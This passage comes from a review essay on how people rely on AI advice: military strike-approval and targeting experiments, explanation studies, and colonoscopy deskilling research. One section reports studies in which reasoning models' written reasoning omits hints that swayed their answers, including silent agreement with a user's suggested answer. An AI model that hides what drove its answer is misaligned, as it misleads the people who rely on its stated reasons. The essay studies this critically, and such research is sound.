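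The regression gives another reason for doubt about AI training in particular. Cadets had a stronger background in AI than the civilians, but this background did not predict who would follow wrong advice. Perhaps the relevant part of the cadets' education was practice in making decisions under pressure, or perhaps the academy admits people who are harder to sway.

### Approving strikes on a replica targeting system

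*Black Box Warfare*, published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution* in July 2026, comes closer to a real targeting decision. Shereshevsky ran the study with Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross. According to the abstract, which Schneier (2026) reprinted in *AI for Military Support*, they reconstructed the interface and functions of a decision-support system used in military targeting and tested its influence in two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

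Participants considered possible strikes using information from either human intelligence officers or the AI system. The researchers designed the study to look for reluctance to rely on the AI as well as over-reliance. *The Use of Military AI Tools vs. “Traditional” Decision-Making in Targeting Processes*, a University of Haifa project page that predates the results, describes two possible outcomes. People might defer to the AI because it seemed objective, or they might prefer human analysts because there might be nobody to hold accountable for the AI's errors.

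Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human officers. The gap was widest when the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias in this setting but stresses that this is a single study with clear limitations.

This is the most direct evidence of algorithm aversion in targeting, because the source of the information changed how willing participants were to approve a strike. But algorithm aversion in the strict sense requires that participants refused strikes they should have approved, and a lower approval rate doesn't show whether they did.

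Suppose officers review 100 proposed strikes, 20 of which would hit the wrong people. When a human analyst recommends the strikes, they approve 80, including 16 mistaken ones. When the system recommends them, they approve only 60. If all 60 are sound, their judgement is much better. But if they refuse a quarter of the strikes they would otherwise have approved, sound and mistaken alike, they approve 48 sound strikes and 12 mistaken ones, and the share of mistakes is still one in five.

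| Source and pattern of refusals | Sound strikes approved | Mistaken strikes approved | Share of approvals that are mistaken |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Analyst | 64 | 16 | 20% |
| System, extra refusals at random | 48 | 12 | 20% |
| System, every mistaken strike refused | 60 | 0 | 0% |

Officers who refuse strikes at random are no better at recognising a bad target, even though four fewer strikes hit the wrong people. Someone who thinks a mistaken strike is far worse than a missed opportunity may welcome their caution. An army would have to count mistaken approvals and mistaken refusals separately to find out whether its officers can catch the system's errors.

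*Black Box Warfare* also tested whether explanations changed people's decisions. According to Shereshevsky, the gap between the system and the human officers disappeared when participants received more detailed information. The abstract makes a weaker claim, that explanation features reduced algorithm aversion and encouraged "more thoughtful evaluations" of the recommendations.

People may assume that a human analyst has considered matters that don't appear in the file, such as whether families live in the building. They may not assume the same of software that gives only a recommendation, and details about its sources could make up for that. This would explain the result, but so would the simpler possibility that more text makes any recommendation look better prepared.

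When the gap closes, participants are treating the two sources more alike, but they may not be catching more errors. A detailed explanation based on a false record, like the barracks entry, could persuade an officer to approve a strike she would otherwise have refused. To test whether explanations improve judgement, experimenters would need to include recommendations they know to be wrong.

In a study from the National Intelligence University (2023), an American government college, experienced professionals did cognitive tasks more accurately when an AI agent gave them relatively explainable recommendations. Yet people who rated themselves as experts engaged only grudgingly with the more sophisticated algorithms. Willingness and accuracy therefore need separate measurements, because someone who looked only at these people's attitude might have concluded that the advice was useless to them.

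### Labels on a live target

In *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues report an experiment with 81 trainee officers at the Australian Defence Force Academy in August and September 2024. The trainees could watch the person they might shoot, whereas operators in the Israeli study judged information that somebody else had gathered.

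Each trainee played a gunner operating a remote weapon from a shelter 500 metres away, with orders to protect colleagues on a reconnaissance mission. The trainee watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds each and could click a mouse to shoot, but the rules allowed shooting only after "positive identification" of hostile intent. Trainees were also told that civilians in the area carried weapons, so carrying a gun was not enough to show hostile intent.

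In one series of clips, a stranger came out of a cabin with a rifle or a camera. In the other, a man or woman walked past with a gun or a phone. Some clips had no labels, while others had boxes and labels like those produced by object-recognition software. Some of the labels were wrong. For each clip, the researchers had decided in advance whether the rules of engagement and the laws of war permitted the trainee to shoot.

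Neither correct nor incorrect labels made a statistically significant difference to the trainees' decisions. Dobos and colleagues conclude that trainees relied mainly on what they could see. Optimists who expect such labels to prevent mistakes and pessimists who expect false ones to cause them both assume that soldiers will take notice of the labels.

What the person was carrying mattered much more. The paper reports estimates from a statistical model, which the standard logistic formula converts into approximate shares of correct decisions, averaged over the clips' other features.

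| Clips | Person carried a weapon | Person carried a camera or phone |
|---|---:|---:|
| Cabin, higher resolution | 93% | 29% |
| Cabin, lower resolution | 82% | 14% |
| Passer-by, higher resolution | 96% | 94% |
| Passer-by, lower resolution | 98% | 87% |

If these calculations are right, trainees shot the person with the camera in most of the cabin clips. There were therefore many mistakes that correct labels could prevent, and trainees were often wrong to be confident in what they saw. They usually held their fire when they saw the person with the phone, so labels could help little in those clips.

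The result was not statistically significant, but with only 81 people, the experiment could have missed a useful effect. In the sharper cabin clips, the estimated effect of correct labels was zero, with a fairly wide margin of error. The data are consistent with correct labels raising the share of right decisions about the camera from 29% to roughly 38%, or lowering it to 22%, and a change of that size would matter to an army. Still, the experiment makes it unlikely that correct labels would have prevented most of these mistakes.

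The researchers had told trainees that the labels could be wrong, and they suggest this warning made some trainees ignore the labels altogether. They also suggest that people prefer their own senses, which they have used all their lives, to an unfamiliar technology. They accept that labels might matter more in complex or stressful situations, where the right choice is less obvious.

### What senior officers say they would trust

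Cadets and trainees are many years away from deciding which systems an army buys. In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) surveyed more senior officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023. Most were between 36 and 55, and American generals and admirals come from this group.

Lushenko used a conjoint experiment, in which participants rate invented examples whose features vary at random, so researchers can estimate how much each feature changes the rating. Each officer read nine descriptions of a new military technology that used AI in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The descriptions differed in nine features, including the technology's purpose, its accuracy, how much control people had over it, how many civilians it killed and who regulated it. Officers rated their trust from strong distrust to strong trust, and Lushenko converted these ratings to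 a scale from 0 to 1.

Officers' average trust was 0.70 for the most accurate technology and 0.59 for the least accurate. It was 0.68 when people and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. Officers also trusted manually operated AI less than AI under shared control, so more human control did not always mean more trust. They gave higher ratings to AI that gathered intelligence than to AI that carried out strikes.

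Civilian deaths had the largest effect on officers' trust. Trust was 0.31 lower for technology with the highest number of civilian deaths than for technology with the lowest, after adjusting for the other features. Officers also trusted regulated technology more than unregulated technology, but whether the regulation was American or international made almost no difference. Whether China, Russia or an American ally had adopted the same technology also made little difference.

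These answers show that senior officers don't trust AI unconditionally, but the survey measured stated trust, not reliance. No officer received a recommendation or had to find an error in one. The descriptions also included information that an operator would want but rarely has, such as how many civilians the technology ended up killing. An officer who says she would distrust an inaccurate system may still follow its advice if she doesn't know how inaccurate it is.

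The survey also can't show whether officers hold AI to a different standard from people. They might have been just as unhappy with a human staff whose plans killed thousands of civilians. *Black Box Warfare* can address that question because it compared AI and human sources. Lushenko adds that his survey did not reproduce the anxiety and lack of sleep of a real crisis, and that some randomly generated descriptions were unrealistic, such as a communications relay that killed civilians.

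### Officers planning with software

Besides choosing targets, officers plan which units go where and in what order, and there is often no single right answer to compare their plan with. *Decision Aids for Adversarial Planning in Military Operations* (2016) describes an older test at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, with two teams of eight US Army majors and lieutenant colonels. One team planned by hand, and the other did the same tasks with decision aids that included a battle-planning program called CADET.

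The experimenters worried that the software would make officers plan by the book, rely less on intuition and become more predictable to an enemy. They watched both teams work, compared the plans and concluded that these fears were unfounded. But with only one team in each condition, they couldn't separate the effect of the software from ordinary differences between two groups of officers. If the team with the software included an unusually inventive planner, its plans might have looked original despite the software.

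The comparison also provides little evidence of how well the officers checked the program's work. They might have produced good plans because they corrected the program's mistakes, or because it made none that mattered. To find out, an experimenter would have to plant a flaw in a proposed plan, such as a bridge too weak for tanks, and see whether anyone noticed.

### Why the results differ

Some of these results conflict with the laboratory experiments on civilians, in which people often followed wrong advice. They conflict partly because Kahn and colleagues counted wrong answers, while *Black Box Warfare* compared approval for strikes. Officers could be reluctant to approve the system's strikes in general and still fail to notice the ones it got wrong.

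The Australian trainees watched the person they might shoot, and the cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide. An officer who receives a name that software picked out from phone records may have nothing similar to look at. She can read about the person's calls but can't see whether he is a fighter. People who ignore a label on a video may therefore rely much more on a system that finds patterns in data they couldn't search themselves.

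However, direct evidence alone is not enough to stop people from following wrong advice. The students in Skitka and colleagues' simulated cockpit followed most of the aid's wrong instructions despite reliable gauges and a warning similar to the one in the Australian study, so that warning is unlikely to fully explain the Australian result. But the students had several tasks at once, while the trainees watched a single scene and made one decision. The cockpit aid was also rarely wrong, which gave the students more reason to trust it.

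Frequent errors may have made the cadets more suspicious. Their adviser was wrong about half the time, and in the easier trials they could see enough of the aircraft to notice. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. An army would not knowingly buy a system that is wrong half the time, so officers using a more accurate one may be less alert than the cadets were.

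Volume and time can matter as much as attitude. In Shereshevsky's illustration, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year and an AI system finds 50 a day. If officers approved 80% of the analysts' targets but only 60% of the system's, they would approve 80 strikes a year from the analysts and 10,950 from the system. They would approve over a hundred times as many of the system's strikes despite being more sceptical of each recommendation.

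An officer who spent ten minutes on each of those 50 targets would need more than eight hours a day. With only an hour, she would have 72 seconds for each. The cadets and trainees also had to decide quickly, but they had only 10 or 12 cases and knew they would soon be finished. Their results can't show how carefully an officer would read the fiftieth file of the day, or how she would behave if her commander expected a certain number of strikes by evening.

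Such expectations come from the organisation, so testing individuals may not reveal them. According to an article from Georgia Tech (2026), permissive Israeli rules of engagement probably explain more of the civilian deaths in Gaza than automation bias does. Kahn and colleagues make a related point about procedures that require soldiers to trust a system more than its accuracy justifies. A soldier who follows such a procedure may approve a wrong target despite her own doubts. Reports of rapid approvals in real operations could therefore be true even if most soldiers are reluctant to rely on algorithms, though Kahn and colleagues dispute some of these reports.

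Without real stakes, participants may be less careful than they would be in combat, but rejecting a recommendation also has no consequences for them. In a real operation, an officer who rejects a correct warning may lose soldiers, and one who turns down a target may have to explain to her commander why an enemy escaped. Lushenko cites a 2019 study by Macdonald and Schneider in which soldiers preferred crewed aircraft to drones when troops were under fire. This suggests that danger can make soldiers less willing to rely on unfamiliar technology, but a drone still has a human pilot, and the soldiers were stating a preference rather than checking a recommendation.

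## Experiments on showing people the system's reasons

In *Black Box Warfare*, more detailed information made soldiers as willing to approve strikes recommended by the system as strikes based on human intelligence. The experiment didn't show whether they also caught more mistakes, and an explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them check it.

Suppose a system answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Without explanations, an operator accepts 80% of the right answers and 50% of the wrong ones, so 74 of her decisions are right. Explanations make her trust the system more, so she accepts 90% of the right answers and 75% of the wrong ones. Now 77 of her decisions are right, but she catches five of the system's errors instead of ten.

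Researchers have to include wrong advice to find out whether explanations help people catch errors. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a benefit, but its experiment used only correct advice, so participants could have improved just by trusting the software more.

Explanations take several forms. Feature weights show how much each input adds to or subtracts from a result, such as $350,000 added to the price of a flat for each bathroom. Software that reads images can colour the regions that most affected its output, such as a patch of lung on an X-ray. It can also display similar past cases, such as labelled photographs of birds that resemble the one in a new picture. A confidence score is a number beside the recommendation, such as 63% beside the verdict that a book review is favourable. Source data is the material an answer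 is based on, such as the encyclopedia sentence that gives Albert Einstein's birthplace as Ulm. Written reasons are an argument in ordinary language, such as two sentences on why one answer to a logic puzzle must be correct.

### A pricing formula that people could see

Rudin argues for readable models on the assumption that people who can see how a model works can spot its mistakes. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues tested this in four experiments, reported in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018). A total of 3,800 people recruited online estimated the prices of flats, nearly all with help from a model.

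Every participant who was given the model saw the same flats and essentially the same predicted prices. Some also saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. One version of the formula used only those two features, and another used eight.

The first experiment had 1,250 participants. After some practice, they guessed what the model would predict for each flat, saw its prediction and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who saw the two-feature formula were the best at guessing the model's predictions, so they understood it better. But on ordinary flats they followed the model no more closely than people who had an eight-feature model and no formula. On average, participants would have been more accurate if they had always accepted the model's price.

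The last two flats were unusual. One was a real flat with one bedroom and two bathrooms, which the model overpriced. People without a model estimated its price more accurately than people with one, and among those with a model, people who saw its formula made larger errors than people who didn't. The other was an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The bathrooms alone added more than a million dollars to its predicted price, which anyone who saw the formula could work out. Yet these people's estimates were closer to the inflated price than those of people who didn't see the formula. A second experiment, with prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave much the same results.

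Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the extra numbers distracted people from the strange layout. People who had correctly guessed the model's high price might also have let that guess influence their own estimate. The fourth experiment removed the guessing step, and the visible formula still made people worse at correcting the mistake. Some participants also saw a red message about the flat's unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Their estimates departed further from the model's price, and among them the formula no longer made a significant difference. The formula also did no detectable harm in the third experiment, where people wrote down their own estimates before they learned about the model.

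The researchers could tell from the formula that the model would overvalue extra bathrooms, and they used this to design the odd flats. But they were looking for a weakness, while the participants were trying to price one flat after another. A defence lawyer who studies a formula to challenge one client's score is more like the researchers. The experiments are therefore a stronger argument against showing formulas to busy operators than against using readable models in court.

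### Highlighted words and written arguments

Many experiments on explanations used systems far more accurate than the participants. In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people were right 51% of the time on their own and 75% of the time with the AI and its explanations, while the AI alone was right 87% of the time. When the gap is that wide, an explanation can raise accuracy just by persuading people to defer to the system.

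Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this by choosing questions on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. The 1,626 participants either judged whether beer or book reviews were positive or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The AI judged 84% of the reviews correctly, and participants earned an extra bonus only if they got more than 90% right, so they couldn't earn it by copying the AI.

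Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and a confidence score. Others also saw an explanation, which was highlighted text for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. On the beer reviews, people got 82% right on their own, 89% with the recommendation and score, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its recommendation. Adding an explanation to the recommendation and score did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

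The averages hid two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. But on the book reviews, the explanation improved accuracy by 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that most people could spot the AI's mistakes on the book reviews themselves and learned to rely on it less.

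One of the researchers wrote the arguments for the logic questions, including a plausible case for each wrong answer, so participants who received wrong advice were also shown a competent argument for it. Language models can now produce such arguments in seconds.

The researchers also tried explaining only the recommended answer when the AI was confident, and the alternative too when it wasn't. People agreed with the AI less often in the doubtful cases, but their overall accuracy didn't significantly improve. Even so, on the logic questions, 63% of people with this arrangement found the AI useful, compared with 45% of those who saw only a confidence score.

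The confidence score was a useful guide to where the AI was wrong. The AI misjudged seven of the 25 book reviews on which it was least confident (28%) and one of the other 25 (4%). A participant with limited time could sensibly concentrate on the reviews with low scores, though she would probably miss that one error. But the model's original scores matched its real accuracy poorly, and the researchers had to correct them using other reviews, which a vendor may not have done.

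### Heatmaps from a biased model

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested explanations on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. The clinicians received descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely it was that the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or a chronic lung disease.

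Each clinician was due to see two cases without AI, three with a reasonably accurate model and three with a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw a heatmap with the advice, a coloured overlay showing which parts of the X-ray had most affected the model's output. Without AI, clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how many percentage points each kind of advice raised or lowered that figure.

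| Model | Without heatmap | With heatmap |
|---|---:|---:|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps restored about a fifth of the accuracy lost because of the biased model, but the improvement was not statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval ran from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2. A useful benefit is therefore still possible, but heatmaps are unlikely to have restored most of the lost accuracy.

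According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one biased model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted the bones, whose density reveals a person's age, instead of the lungs. This should have made the model's mistakes fairly easy to recognise, but some clinicians still diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who didn't have it.

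A clinician who sees coloured bones must first realise that bones are a poor reason to diagnose pneumonia. She then has to diagnose the patient with only the information she had before. She can't simply reverse the model's advice, because an 82-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model predicted it for a bad reason.

Heatmaps also added little to a more ordinary system. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of such studies, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap of the important regions. The improvement from adding the heatmap was not significant. In a survey covered by the same review, 97 clinicians rated heatmaps as highly understandable and trustworthy. A hospital that relied on such a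 survey could easily buy a feature that doctors like but that doesn't improve their diagnoses.

### Explanations that make an answer cheaper to check

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with a particular decision only to the extent that it lets the person verify the recommendation. Fok and Weld suggest that this is why so many explanations disappoint. Most describe how the software reached its answer, which often doesn't help the person check whether the answer is right.

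If software reports only that a maze has a way out, a person must either trust it or solve the maze herself. If it also draws the route, she can trace the line and see whether it crosses a wall. In an experiment of this kind, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone.

When people can easily check a system's answers, even a bad system can be useful. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels pictures correctly only 10% of the time but whose explanations always show whether it is right. Someone who accepts its correct answers and labels the rest herself with 80% accuracy gets 82% right overall.

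Researchers sorted 29 earlier results by whether the explanation allowed people to verify the AI's answer. In all five results where it did, people and AI together outperformed either alone. They did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three, a recommendation and confidence score without the explanation had achieved the same.

The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld did the sorting themselves after the results were known, and the categories leave room for judgement. They count a quiz experiment by Feng and Boyd-Graber as a success, but Bansal and colleagues, including Fok and Weld, had earlier listed what appears to be the same experiment among those where the AI would have done better alone. People also struggle to improve on an AI that is far more accurate than they are, whatever explanation they get, so some of the 21 failures may have more to do with that gap than with the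 explanations.

The theory fits most of the results above. A formula doesn't show people what a flat is worth, and highlighted praise in a beer review doesn't settle what the reviewer thought overall. The red message about the odd flat is an exception. It didn't let anyone verify a price, but it helped people correct the model by alerting them that the case was unusual, which is a reason to doubt any model. People can benefit from knowing when a system is likely to fail even if they can't check its answer.

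Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose an obviously bad reason, such as a lung cancer diagnosis based on a mark outside the lung. Jabbour and colleagues' biased model resembled this example, but the heatmaps still made little difference. Software can also give a wrong answer for a reason that looks sound, in which case the explanation contains nothing suspicious.

Even in a maze, seeing a route doesn't always let a person verify the system's answer. If the route runs through a wall, the person knows that this route is wrong but not that the maze has no exit. And if the question is which of three exits is nearest, a route to one of them doesn't prove that it is the nearest. Fok and Weld expect that people would need to see the shortest route to all three, though they haven't tested this. Officers choosing between plans usually face this harder kind of question. A system can show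 that a road is passable, but to check that it is the safest road, an officer needs the same information about the alternatives, including any that the software removed from the options.

Some decisions cannot be checked this way when they are made, because nobody can yet verify whether a defendant will commit a crime next year. Source data also helps only if it is correct, which the false barracks entry was not. Readers accept the sentence about Ulm as proof of where Einstein was born because they trust the encyclopedia.

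### The illusion of understanding

People are poor judges of whether an explanation has taught them anything. They tend to overestimate how well they understand complicated things, which psychologists call the "illusion of explanatory depth". For example, many people believe they know how a bicycle works until they have to explain it.

In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in 40 people working under supervision and 107 working alone online. Participants saw a table of loan applications, each with an AI's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading marked the facts that raised the estimate (red) or lowered it (blue). For example, having three or more dependants lowered one applicant's estimate by 7 percentage points.

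Participants explored the table, wrote an account of how the AI worked and then took an eight-question test. In six questions they predicted the AI's estimate for a new applicant, and in the other two they picked the applicant it would rate as the highest or lowest risk. They rated their own understanding from 1 to 7 after each stage.

| Average self-rating | Supervised | Online |
|---|---:|---:|
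| Before any explanations | not asked | 4.33 |
| After exploring the explanations | 4.60 | 4.75 |
| After writing an account | 3.95 | 4.61 |
| After taking the test | 4.10 | 4.63 |
| After seeing their results | 3.73 | 3.64 |

The supervised group answered an average of 2.85 questions correctly and the online group 2.66, compared with 1.86 expected from random guessing. So participants had learned something, but much less than most of them thought. Taking the test did not lower their ratings of their own understanding. The supervised group had already lowered its ratings after trying to write down how the AI worked. The online group lowered its ratings noticeably only after seeing the results, and they ended up below where they had started.

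A low score would make almost anyone less confident, so the final drop is not surprising. The test also asked people to predict the AI's output, which is different from judging whether a loan is wise. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, people who could predict the model well were still bad at correcting it. But the ratings suggest that questionnaires are an unreliable way to evaluate explanations. If an agency asks its caseworkers whether they understand the software, they may sincerely say yes even when they don't. The agency would learn more by giving them a few cases to predict and showing them how they did.

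### Whether written reasons are the real ones

Researchers call a language model's written reasoning faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. They can't read that process directly, so they often add a hint to a question and see whether the answer changes. If it does, they check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, used this method with multiple-choice questions to test reasoning models, which developers train to write out long working before they answer. When a hint had influenced the answer of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, its working described that influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek's non-reasoning model.

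Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, tested 12 publicly downloadable reasoning models on 498 questions, using six types of hint. Across all models, the hints changed the answer in 10,276 runs. The written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 39.7% of such runs for the worst model and 89.9% for the best. Model family and training method predicted this rate better than model size did. The percentages are approximate, because three methods of classifying the same runs gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

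One type of hint invited the model to agree with a suggested answer, and the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning only 53.9% of the time. Such omissions could easily mislead an officer who writes that she thinks a building is a barracks and asks a language model to assess the evidence. If the model agrees because of her remark but writes only about vehicle movements, she may mistake its agreement for independent support.

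An operator who reads only a model's final answer will usually not learn about the hint. A keyword search found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the models' working but only 28.6% of their final answers. Young interprets this gap as suppression, though a short answer would leave out much of the working anyway.

These rates come from tests with planted hints, which most real questions don't contain. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) examined ordinary test questions without them. Reasoning models generally gave more faithful written reasoning than other models, but it was still not entirely faithful.

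Fok and Weld think that when someone has a single decision to make, being able to check an explanation matters more than whether it is faithful to how the system reached its answer. When a language model answers the bat-and-ball question, anyone can check the sum, so it doesn't matter whether the model actually reproduced the answer from a website. Faithfulness matters more to someone who wants to know where the system will fail next, because invented reasons mislead her about what affects its answers.

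### Matching explanations to kinds of understanding

An operator may need to know what an output means, when it is reliable, why the system produced it in this case, or how she would judge the case without it. Each form of explanation helps with only some of these.

| Form | What it can help an operator understand | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Feature weights | Why the output arose | Whether this case is unusual |
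| Highlighted image regions | Part of why the output arose | What the software detected there |
| Similar past cases | How to judge the case unaided | Whether the resemblance is relevant |
| Confidence score | When the output is reliable, if someone has compared the scores with outcomes | Which of the confident outputs are wrong |
| Source data | How to judge the case unaided | Whether the source is true and complete |
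| Written reasons | How to judge the case unaided, if she can check the argument | Whether these reasons produced the output |

There is little evidence that showing people similar past cases helps them make better decisions. In one image experiment listed by Fok and Weld, people who saw such cases did better than people working alone and better than the AI alone, but so did people who saw only the AI's recommendation and a confidence score.

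Operators can't learn what the output means from any of the six forms. For example, weights or past cases won't correct an Allegheny screener who thinks the system predicts harm to a child, when it predicts the child's removal from home. One accurate sentence in a manual can correct that mistake.

The kinds of explanation that come closest to letting operators properly check a recommendation also require the most skill. A doctor can check a recommendation against the X-ray only if she can still read X-rays without the software.

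## Studies of skill after people have relied on a system

Most studies of medical AI measure how well doctors perform while they use the system, and that performance can improve while the doctors' own skill declines. To detect such a decline, researchers have to test the doctors without the system.

### Lost skill, missing skill and reduced effort

Suppose an endoscopist found polyps in 30 of every 100 patients before her clinic bought detection software. A year later, on days when the software is off, she finds them in 24. She may have lost some of her ability to spot polyps, which is deskilling in the strict sense. Or she may be as able as before but search less hard because she is used to the software's help. Her trainee, who has always had the software, finds polyps in only 20 of every 100 patients when it is off. He may never have learned to search without it, in which case he has not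 lost any skill.

The clinic could ask the endoscopist to search as carefully as she can for a day while a colleague watches. If she got back to 30 immediately, she still had the skill. If she needed weeks of practice, she had probably lost some of it. The trainee's earlier results can't be used as a baseline, so the clinic would have to compare him with trainees who learned without the software.

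A missed polyp is equally bad for the patient in all three cases, but to fix the problem, a clinic needs to know which case it has. The colonoscopy studies published so far cannot fully distinguish the three.

### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covered 19 endoscopists at four Polish centres, each of whom had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The centres introduced polyp-detection software in November and December 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The software turned on automatically on some days and off on others, so the doctors did part of their work without it.

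The researchers compared adenoma detection rates. An adenoma is a common type of polyp that can become cancerous. The detection rate is the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

| Examinations | Patients | Patients with an adenoma found | Rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Without AI, in the three months before its introduction | 795 | 226 | 28.4% |
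| Without AI, in the three months after | 648 | 145 | 22.4% |
| With AI, in the three months after | 734 | 186 | 25.3% |

Without AI, the rate fell by 6.0 percentage points. The uncertainty in a difference between two shares, p₁ and p₂, depends on the numbers of patients, n₁ and n₂. The standard error is

√[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

which is 2.3 percentage points here. The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so it runs from a fall of 1.6 points to a fall of 10.5. The true fall could be small, or it could be more than a third of the original rate.

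This formula treats the patients as unrelated, although each doctor examined many of them. Budzyń and colleagues also used a regression that allowed for differences between doctors and for patients' age and sex. In that regression, the odds of finding an adenoma after AI was introduced were 0.69 times the earlier odds, with an interval from 0.53 to 0.89, and only four of the doctors improved.

The researchers' proposed explanation for this is mostly about effort, although the title refers to deskilling. They suspect that doctors who get used to AI become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists' eyes moved around the screen less when AI was on, and a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected the software to help.

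### Other explanations for the fall

The study had no comparison group of centres that never introduced AI, so anything else that changed that winter could have caused the fall. One large change was that Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The centres used the freed capacity for patients on their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors' total workload may not have risen nearly as much, because the study didn't count screening examinations. But the new patients may have been healthier, or the doctors may have worked faster. The researchers had no data on how long each doctor spent looking.

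Something seems to have lowered detection in examinations with AI as well as in those without it. A randomised trial had found that this software raised detection by about a fifth. If the patients had stayed the same and the doctors had only become worse at working alone, the rate with AI should have been about 34%, a fifth above the original 28.4%. It was 25.3%, which is much closer to the 27% or so expected from adding a fifth to the later rate without AI, 22.4%. Patients with fewer adenomas would lower both rates, but so would doctors who searched less carefully even when the software was on.

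The mix of patients changed between the two periods. The share of men rose from 38% to 45%, which should have raised the detection rate because men have more adenomas. But the median age fell from 62 to 59, which should have lowered the rate, since doctors found adenomas in 36% of patients aged 60 or over and in 15% of younger ones. Adjusting for age and sex barely altered the result, but the adjustment recorded age only as under 60 or not. It also could not account for every difference between the patients in the two periods, because the reason for the examination was unknown for 37% of them.

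The results also varied widely between centres. The later figures in this table follow from the totals that the paper gives for each centre.

| Centre | Before AI | After AI | Change in percentage points |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 58 of 197 (29.4%) | 33 of 157 (21.0%) | −8.4 |
| 2 | 43 of 198 (21.7%) | 23 of 110 (20.9%) | −0.8 |
| 3 | 79 of 199 (39.7%) | 53 of 192 (27.6%) | −12.1 |
| 4 | 46 of 201 (22.9%) | 36 of 189 (19.0%) | −3.8 |

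Rates fell furthest at the two centres where they had been highest. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually good results to be followed by more ordinary ones. If Centre 3's autumn rate was high by chance, it would have dropped in the winter even without AI.

Without Centre 3, the rate falls from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the interval runs from a rise of 0.6 points to a fall of 9.5. Leaving out the centre with the largest fall is bound to weaken the result, so this doesn't refute it, but the statistical case does depend heavily on one clinic. It also depends on a few people, because the rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% for the five female endoscopists and only from 25.2% to 22.4% for the 14 men.

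The doctors showed no sign of missing more of the most dangerous growths. They found about 0.06 advanced adenomas per examination in both periods, and they found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and eight after. These numbers are too small to rule out a difference.

### Studies that found no decline

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025) reached the opposite conclusion in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, which first appeared online about three weeks before the Polish paper. Their hospital in Japan installed detection software in half of its endoscopy rooms and divided patients equally between the rooms. The researchers followed the doctors there from January 2021 to December 2023. They compared 2,356 examinations with AI and 2,356 without it, matched so that the patients were similar.

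The researchers tracked detection with CUSUM, which keeps a running total of how far results exceed or fall short of a target. When plotted, the total changes slope after a small but lasting change in results, even if no single month looks unusual. Doctors who had found adenomas in at least 25% of patients before AI was introduced got better at examinations done without AI. The other doctors showed no significant change.

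The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, published in the same journal, calls this a reassuring signal but notes that the study covered a single centre and that its team included developers of the software. It also contrasts the result with a fall in Poland, which it wrongly describes as occurring "especially among less experienced endoscopists", because all 19 Polish doctors were experienced.

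A larger problem is that doctors may improve over three years even without AI. If practice raised their detection rate by four points and reliance on the software lowered it by two, the researchers would have seen a gain of two points. To separate these effects, they would have needed to compare these doctors with doctors at a similar hospital who never used the software.

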